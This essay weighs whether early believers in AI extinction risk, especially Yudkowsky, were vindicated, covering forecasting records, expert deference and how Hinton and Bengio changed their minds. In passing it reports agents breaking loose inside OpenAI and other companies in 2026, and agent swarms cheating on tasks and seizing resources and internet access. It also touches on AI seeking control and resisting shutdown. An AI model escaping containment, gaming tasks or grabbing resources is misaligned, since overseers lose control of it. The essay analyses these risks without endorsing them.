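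Judging people by their published probabilities is also difficult because, as Ngo pointed out, some researchers report what they believe from their own reading of the arguments, while others adjust for what other people believe. The first group will look more extreme and be wrong more often, even if they read the arguments just as well. If everyone then defers to the more cautious group, original thinkers lose influence for having said what they thought. This is a good reason to keep listening to Yudkowsky's arguments, but a reader shouldn't adopt his 99.5 percent as it stands, because he has not lowered it to account for his colleagues' disagreement.

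### The record a year after the book

On September 16, 2026, a year after their book came out, Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed the year's events with a colleague in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). They report that by March Anthropic had an AI model, Mythos, that could hack as well as a nation state. They also say that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, two months before the break-ins at other companies, and that by August the incident had turned out to be much worse than OpenAI's first account implied. They repeat Dwarkesh Patel's description of swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access.

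These events support an idea Yudkowsky had defended for years, that capable systems would gather resources and evade controls in pursuit of almost any goal. They are awkward for LeCun, who had expected sandboxes to contain early systems, but not for Christiano, who had accepted much of Yudkowsky's idea by 2022 and still put the risk over three years at 15 percent after the incidents.

Forecasters can also get too much credit for being right. In *The Reverent in the Right*, Recht (2026) complains that people treat predictions that come true as a sign of special powers. He notes that critics were complaining about the AI industry before the first large language models, and he considers their complaints just as valid today. Yudkowsky's correct prediction about the break-ins deserves more credit than those complaints, because many experts had called such behaviour implausible, but he shares that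 credit with most of the safety field.

Clara Collier had made a harder criticism when the book appeared. In *More Was Possible*, her review in Asterisk, she writes that roughly the first two thirds of the book repeat the story that Yudkowsky and others told between 2005 and 2008. Since then a field of safety researchers has grown up, and many of them reject parts of that story. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she added that gradual progress is a fairly strong reason to think humanity might survive, and that the book doesn't address it adequately. The reply holds that gradual progress makes no difference, because the book is about an AI able to take over the world, and people get only one try with such an AI, however slowly they approach it.

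The events of 2026 didn't settle this. The agents' escape was the sort of failure that gradual progress should produce, since everyone survived it and investigators could study what went wrong. Collier's hope depends on whether the lessons will still apply to a system strong enough to defeat humanity. Yudkowsky's record doesn't help here, because his view on that question has never been tested.

### What would separate near-certainty from a 20 percent risk

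Defenders of the book sometimes argue for a much weaker claim than its thesis. In an exchange under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant said that nobody could be more than 90 percent confident in all the steps of the optimistic case, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that the book doesn't argue for a 10 percent chance and that he wasn't disputing one. Evidence that the chance is at least 10 percent can't count as a success for people who were nearly certain of ruin.

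Events that are likely under both of two theories, such as the July break-ins, can do little to show which theory is right. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to Yudkowsky's theory, under which extinction is 99 percent likely, and a 90 percent chance to a moderate theory, under which it is 20 percent likely. Her overall estimate of extinction is about 28 percent. If break-ins like those of July were 90 percent likely under Yudkowsky's theory and 60 percent likely under the moderate one, seeing them would raise her credence in his theory to 14 percent and her overall estimate to 31 percent. To go from 28 to 95 percent, she would have to see something about 170 times as likely under his theory as under the moderate one.

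More capable models, faster AI research and further escapes would do little to distinguish near-certainty from a 20 percent estimate, since people at 20 percent expect all of these too. Results from alignment research could be better evidence, because Christiano's hopes depend on remedies found in small models and on help from AI systems. If remedies kept working through several large jumps in ability, and AI systems proposed new ones that held up when independent teams tried to break them, near-certainty would look much less reasonable. If remedies repeatedly failed all at once when models improved, and the AI systems' proposals looked convincing but failed under testing, people at 20 percent should raise their estimates substantially.

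If bad results with weak systems would raise a pessimist's confidence in doom, good results must lower it. She might answer that success with weak systems is meaningless because only the first dangerous one counts, but then she can't treat failure with them as support either. Suppose she is 95 percent sure of doom and thinks a test has a 90 percent chance of going badly. If a bad result would raise her to 95.5 percent, a good one has to lower her to 90.5, because the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her current 95 percent.

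Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, attacked the book's case as unfalsifiable. They have an interest in the answer, since they report that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. If they mean that no observation could refute the case, they are wrong, because people living alongside a superintelligence built with present methods would refute it. But that test would come too late to help anyone decide whether to take the risk, so the pessimists need to name earlier results that would change their minds.

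Predicted dates don't distinguish the two views well either. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even. If he meant 50 percent and a more moderate person says 10 percent, surviving the decade would favour the moderate by only 1.8 to 1. It would favour her even less if governments had stopped companies from building superintelligence, since Soares expects extinction only if someone builds it.

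People who are far from certain of doom can also give alarming short-range estimates. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who said in November 2026 that there was a "maybe 20%" chance of misaligned AI ending normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war. A 20 percent risk repeated every year would compound to 89 percent over a decade, well above the "better than even" chance that Soares gave for extinction. Shlegeris did not say the risk would stay that high, and his estimate included milder disasters. But a reader who compared only these figures could easily mistake which man is nearly certain of doom.

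Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed that people rethink their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. That would be a fair test of claims that AGI is imminent, but slow progress wouldn't show that alignment is easy. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, set a better example. They had published a detailed scenario with numbers and dates, and they later found that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they then revised to about 75 percent. Yudkowsky and Christiano could do the same for alignment by stating in advance how likely each thinks it is that a particular safety method will still work on the next generation of models. Outsiders would learn more about whose probabilities to trust from a few dozen such forecasts than from anything Yudkowsky wrote in 1999.

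## Whether mainstream acceptance vindicated the early believers

By late 2026, the people who had worried about AI extinction since the 2000s shared that worry with two of the three 2018 Turing Award winners and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies. Whether this vindicates them depends on which of their beliefs were right. They had said that the risk deserved serious study. Some had also thought catastrophe likely, and had trusted their own reading of the arguments while most experts disagreed. Someone can be right that a danger deserves study but far too sure that it will kill everyone, and can also reach a true conclusion by a method that usually leads to false ones.

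The call for serious study has held up best, because it required only a real possibility of disaster. In Field's survey, 77 percent of AI experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Only 111 people took part, but their answers show how a field can accept a subject without accepting the alarming numbers attached to it. Someone who applied modesty carefully would also have favoured more safety research by 2016, so the believers were about a decade ahead of that position and much further ahead of the people who used modesty to dismiss the subject.

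Nothing has tested the early believers' probabilities yet. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the fact that people are alive in 2026 is consistent with both a 99 percent and a 1 percent chance that one would kill everyone. Expert agreement doesn't settle the matter either. If it did, it would count against the people who are nearly certain of extinction, because the typical AI researcher's estimate was about 5 percent both before and after the warnings of 2023, and Hinton and Bengio arrived at 10 to 20 percent.

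That leaves the policy of trusting oneself over the experts, which people can judge only by how it performs across many disputes.

### Bregman's two camps

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman (2026) makes the boldest case for the believers. He asks readers to imagine two groups of experts, one that says reasonable things but has been wrong for over a decade, and another that sounds insane but has been right. He used to side with the reasonable group, and he thought the young researchers he met who had devoted their careers to the risk of rogue AI were wasting their talent. He changed his mind after comparing the groups' predictions.

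Bregman's main example of a failed skeptic is the technology critic Ed Zitron, who in 2024 called generative AI a dead end that had peaked. In 2025 Zitron wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company should fire its chief executive. A year later Gemini had 750 million. Bregman relies on the engineer Dan Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, which checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong.

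Bregman puts Daniel Kokotajlo on the other side. In 2021, when the best language models still answered that a foot has two eyes, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. He was also the lead author on *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario in which AI starts to automate AI research and most of humanity dies in 2030. Bregman reports that events are now five months ahead of the scenario, after lagging behind it in 2025. He cites METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounts for roughly 80 percent of the speedup.

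Broader evidence also supports him, since people who deferred to skeptics about AI's limits over the past decade have often been wrong. Superforecasters underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament, and Todd found that even his own March 2025 article, which many readers accused of repeating company hype, had underestimated AI progress over the next 18 months. The pattern predates chatbots. According to The New Yorker, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said in October 2014 that it would take at least twenty more years of basic research to get machines to describe pictures. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top".

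But Bregman's argument depends heavily on the people he chose. Zitron mostly writes about the technology business, and several of his failed predictions have little to do with AI's dangers. In a November 2024 talk, for instance, he described Meta as "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22 percent in 2025. His errors don't show that LeCun is wrong about loss of control, or that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about slow institutions. Another writer could also choose less impressive believers. Before checking Zitron, Luu had checked well-known futurists and found them generally wrong in both their predictions and their reasoning. One of them was Ray Kurzweil, who had long predicted that machines would surpass people.

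Kokotajlo's success doesn't automatically count as the early believers' success either. He wrote his forecast when large language models already existed and were visibly improving. Bregman says that those who got AI right a decade ago made "one spectacularly successful bet", namely that steadily growing computing power and better algorithms would keep producing more capable machines. But in 2008 Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter much more than computing power. Treating Kokotajlo's successes and Yudkowsky's warnings as one group's record therefore gives some members more credit than they earned.

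In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) agrees with Bregman that forecasts of capabilities seem to favour the alarmed camp over many of its critics. He is still skeptical that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence and transform the world almost at once. He thinks the best skeptical arguments dispute only the speed and scale of change, not its direction. This seems a fairer reading of the evidence than Bregman's. A forecaster who was right that agents would browse the web has earned some trust about what agents will be able to do next year, but much less about whether they will release biological weapons in 2030, which also depends on the agents' goals and on how well people defend themselves.

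Williams knows of no skeptical argument that refutes the alarmed camp, so he thinks skeptics have to accept that it might be right. He thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in what societies decide to do.

### Lewis's test of a private argument

Lewis advised anyone with a new argument against the experts to publish it and see whether the experts changed their minds. He also mentioned a way to bet on this. A contrarian and a skeptic hire an expert to read the argument, and the skeptic pays the fee if the expert's opinion shifts substantially, while the contrarian pays if it doesn't.

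In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked the researchers what they thought. Gates later contacted 86 of them again, and 82 replied. About half said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work.

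This is a respectable result for the early believers. The interviews took place months before ChatGPT appeared, so the researchers probably changed their minds mainly because of the arguments. But they were reporting that change to the person who had tried to persuade them, and a lasting change can still be small. The surveys recorded no comparable shift in the field between 2016 and 2023. If most researchers had encountered the believers' arguments and found them compelling, their estimates should have risen.

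Perhaps most AI experts had never encountered the arguments. Even in Field's later survey, most experts were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, one of the believers' central ideas. If so, Lewis's test hasn't really been applied to the field, so the field hasn't failed it. Hinton and Bengio had encountered the arguments years before they became alarmed, which makes their accounts especially useful.

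### What changed Hinton's mind

The New Yorker recorded a conversation between Hinton and Nick Bostrom at a Royal Society conference in London in 2015. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and called himself one of the hopeless, because he thought governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The reporter then asked whether people could control such an AI, and Hinton replied that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

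So Hinton already accepted an important part of the believers' case eight years before he resigned from Google, but it hadn't affected what he did. He later told The Spectator, in *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, that he had "always kind of ignored" the possibility that AI would wipe out humanity. He was shocked that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny.

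In RNZ's *Artificial intelligence found to be 'superior to biological intelligence'* (2024), he gives a more technical reason. Early in 2023 he was trying to make AI use less energy, and came to think that digital computers might have an advantage over brains. If 10,000 copies of a neural network each study a different part of the internet, they can share what they learned almost at once, whereas people have to teach one another slowly.

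Both reasons concern how intelligent machines could become, and how soon, and neither comes from the early literature on AI risk. But to explain why intelligent machines would be dangerous, Hinton used an argument that the early believers had made for years. In a talk two days after his resignation became public, Hinton said that an AI able to set its own subgoals would quickly realise that getting more control helps with almost any other goal, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

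### What changed Bengio's mind

Bengio describes his change of mind in more detail in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He says he read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019 and understood the argument that AI might pursue something other than what people intended. This made him more aware of the danger, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and he thought it would probably work so differently from existing systems that nobody could yet design safety measures for it.

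When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how often it appeared to reason. GPT-4 was better still, apparently without any fundamentally new design. Bengio had published arguments that deep learning lacked an ingredient needed for deliberate reasoning, and he had spent over two years on a method that might supply it. He now had to consider that the gap might be small. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He read more about AI safety only after that, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. TIME reports that he needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust.

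By his own account, this expert encountered a good argument, couldn't refute it, and carried on as before. Some of his reasons were sound. If human-level AI is a century away, the argument in Russell's book can be correct and still give a researcher little to do. But he also says he had been "looking the other way" because it hurts to think that one's life's work might be destructive, and he suspects that people in his position look for reassuring arguments.

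Lewis's test works only if experts respond to arguments on their merits. Yudkowsky had said that AI researchers would stay calm for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and Bengio, one of the most eminent of them, now says that this was partly true of him. His account weakens the test, but it is one man's recollection, written after he changed sides. A researcher who still held Bengio's 2019 views would call his doubts at the time good judgement. Bengio also warns that bias probably still affects his thinking, and he considers certainty of doom as closed-minded as ridiculing other people's fears as science fiction.

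Both men changed their minds mainly because of new AI systems, so their change of mind is limited evidence about whether the believers' earlier confidence was justified. Suppose an amateur calculates that a bridge is unsafe, and the engineers disagree. Ten years later cracks appear, and the engineers close the bridge. The cracks show that the amateur's conclusion was right. But people can also reach true conclusions through bad calculations, so the quality of the calculation depends on whether it predicted cracks of that kind.

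The early believers were poor at predicting how AI would arrive. They generally did not expect companies to spend billions training networks on human writing, and Yudkowsky's picture of a small team in a basement was far from what happened. They were better at predicting how capable systems would behave, as the break-ins of July 2026 showed. They therefore deserve credit for the argument about goals that Hinton later used, but much less for predicting the kind of AI that led him to use it.

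### Agreement that the believers helped to produce

The early believers also spent years building the field that now partly agrees with them. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a hostile history of the rationalist movement, Duncan (2026) writes that the movement's alumni staff AI companies, safety institutes and the philanthropic organisations that decide what counts as AI safety. He describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025 where nearly 500 people, many of them employees of such organisations, sang and listened to readings about the possible end of humanity.

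Money also helped the idea spread. In 2015 Elon Musk pledged ten million dollars for AI safety research. The New Yorker noted that academics applied for the money rather than mocking him, and that Bostrom's institute helped judge the applications.

Spending like this can make a field look more worried without persuading anyone in it. Suppose 500 of 10,000 researchers think AI might cause extinction, and donors then pay to train 500 more people who already agree. The worried share rises from 5 to 9.5 percent, although none of the original researchers has changed their mind. Anyone who takes agreement as a sign that the argument was good should count only the people it persuaded, not those the movement recruited.

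That rules out many of the safety researchers whose warnings drew attention in 2026, but not Hinton or Bengio. Both were famous long before there was money in AI safety, and Bengio began his research career in 1986. They talked to believers and read their books, which is a legitimate way for an argument to spread. The objection therefore leaves the believers with far fewer converts, including two very eminent ones. It also doesn't show whether the danger is real, because people who had discovered a real danger would have raised money and trained successors too.

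### One big win

Discussing his essay in 2017, Lewis said the best defence of immodesty would be a record of successful disagreements with experts. He added that he saw the rationalist community as "having one big win (re. AI), yet little else".

He said this years before Hinton and Bengio raised the alarm about AI risk, so he must have meant something more limited than what people now call vindication. A meeting at Asilomar, in California, had ended in doubt about whether the subject was worth pursuing. After a later meeting, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to keep AI "robust and beneficial". By 2017 the rationalists had won attention for their subject, but most experts still thought a good outcome much more likely than a bad one. Deep learning had transformed the field between the two meetings, so even this early success may have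 owed as much to new systems as to arguments.

Lewis thought the rest of the record was poor. He said that specialists in subjects such as animal consciousness, free will and quantum mechanics were usually unimpressed by the rationalists' answers, even when they agreed with the conclusions. He gave the example of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, where Yudkowsky and his colleagues believed they had made a major advance. According to Lewis, several academic decision theorists had seen the work, and their reactions ranged from lukewarm to scathing. A defender of the rationalists replied that new ideas can take decades to spread through a field, which is true but could also be said in defence of a bad idea. Lewis admitted that he was not a decision theorist and was mostly reporting what he had heard. Another participant said that physicists had seemed less dismissive than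 Lewis claimed.

Someone else in the discussion pointed out that Yudkowsky had joked about his own "amazing bet-losing capability", while the economist Bryan Caplan, who nearly always sides with the consensus, had won every bet. Losing most of one's bets against the consensus suggests that the consensus was usually right. It isn't necessarily a sign of bad judgement, since someone offered ten-to-one odds can lose most of the time and still profit.

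One success is weak evidence for a method because bad methods produce successes too. A group that makes ten unpopular claims, each with a one in ten chance of being true, will get at least one right about 65 percent of the time. People will also hear much more about that group than about groups that got nothing right. Dozens of correct forecasts about AI add little evidence if they all rest on the same assumption that progress would continue. To show that the policy works in general, its defenders would have to list every dispute in which they trusted their own judgment over that of experts and count how many they won.

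AI might still be a special case in which outsiders could do better than experts, perhaps because nobody rewarded experts for studying the danger. This would justify immodesty about AI and similar subjects, but not about quantum mechanics.

### The price of waiting for the experts

The importance of this one success is a better argument for immodesty than the number of successes. If AI threatens everyone's survival, recognizing that early could matter more than being right about a hundred smaller questions. Lewis concedes that modesty is slow, because a modest person has to wait for experts to absorb new evidence. He mentions slavery as a case where being slow to see a wrong did terrible harm. He replies that modesty also protects people from waves of mistaken sentiment, which he thinks are more common, though he doesn't count cases of either kind.

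The delay grows if experts defer to one another. One reader of Lewis's essay simulated a crowd whose members guess a cow's weight in turn, each combining their own estimate from looking at the cow with the average guess so far. The more weight they gave the average, the longer the crowd took to reach the right answer.

Deferring to the crowd can preserve an early error. Suppose the first guess is badly wrong, and later observers are right on average when they judge for themselves. If nobody defers, the average of a hundred guesses keeps about 1 percent of the original error. If everyone gives half the weight to the crowd, it keeps about 11 percent, and if they give nine tenths, about 66 percent. People can avoid this by announcing their independent judgments and deferring only in private, as Lewis recommends. AI researchers don't seem to have done so before 2023. Bengio writes that his reasons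 for setting the danger aside were common in his field, so each researcher's calm may have reassured the others.

It is hard to say how much harm the delay did. If Bengio had become alarmed when he read Russell in 2019, he might have spent the next four years on safety rather than helping machines to reason. But if he was right that nobody could design safety measures for unknown systems, much of the early work would have been wasted. MIRI started early but failed to describe an AI that would let people switch it off.

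Whether to wait also depends on how often contrarian warnings turn out to be true. Suppose a society hears 100 of them, and a proper investigation of each costs $1 billion. If it investigates them all immediately, it spends $100 billion. If it waits until the experts accept a warning, it spends nothing on the false ones, but each true one costs it $1 billion for the investigation and $19 billion in harm from starting late.

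| True warnings out of 100 | Cost of investigating all of them now | Cost of waiting for the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| 5 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 20 | $100 billion | $400 billion |

Investigating leads to a smaller expected loss than waiting if more than 5 percent of the warnings are true. That threshold is the loss from responding divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from delay, which here is 1/(1 + 19).

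More drastic responses make sense only if a higher share of warnings are true. If the society halts a technology after each warning, at a cost of $100 billion a time, and delay still does $19 billion of harm, about 84 percent of the warnings have to be true before acting at once is cheaper. If delay does $900 billion of harm, 10 percent is enough. For a warning of extinction, the harm could be far greater and the break-even share far lower. But a society that halted a technology whenever anyone predicted extinction would soon halt most technologies, so it would need to screen the warnings, for example by asking whether any established experts found the argument plausible, as Russell did with AI.

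The costs don't affect whether a warning is true, so they aren't a reason to believe the contrarians. If 20 of the 100 warnings are true and nothing distinguishes one from another, the society should investigate all of them but expect each to be false. It should side with the contrarians against the experts only if more than half of the warnings are true. Nobody has counted, but Lewis thought that even the best contrarians fell short of half.

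Bengio illustrates the difference between belief and preparation with two physicists who disagreed in 1939 about what caution required. Enrico Fermi, who gave a nuclear chain reaction only a 10 percent chance, considered it conservative to play that possibility down. Leo Szilard considered it conservative to assume that the reaction would happen and to take every precaution. Although Fermi's standard suits a scientist deciding what to believe, Szilard's is better for a government deciding what to prepare for. Szilard's precautions would have made sense even if Fermi's estimate was right.
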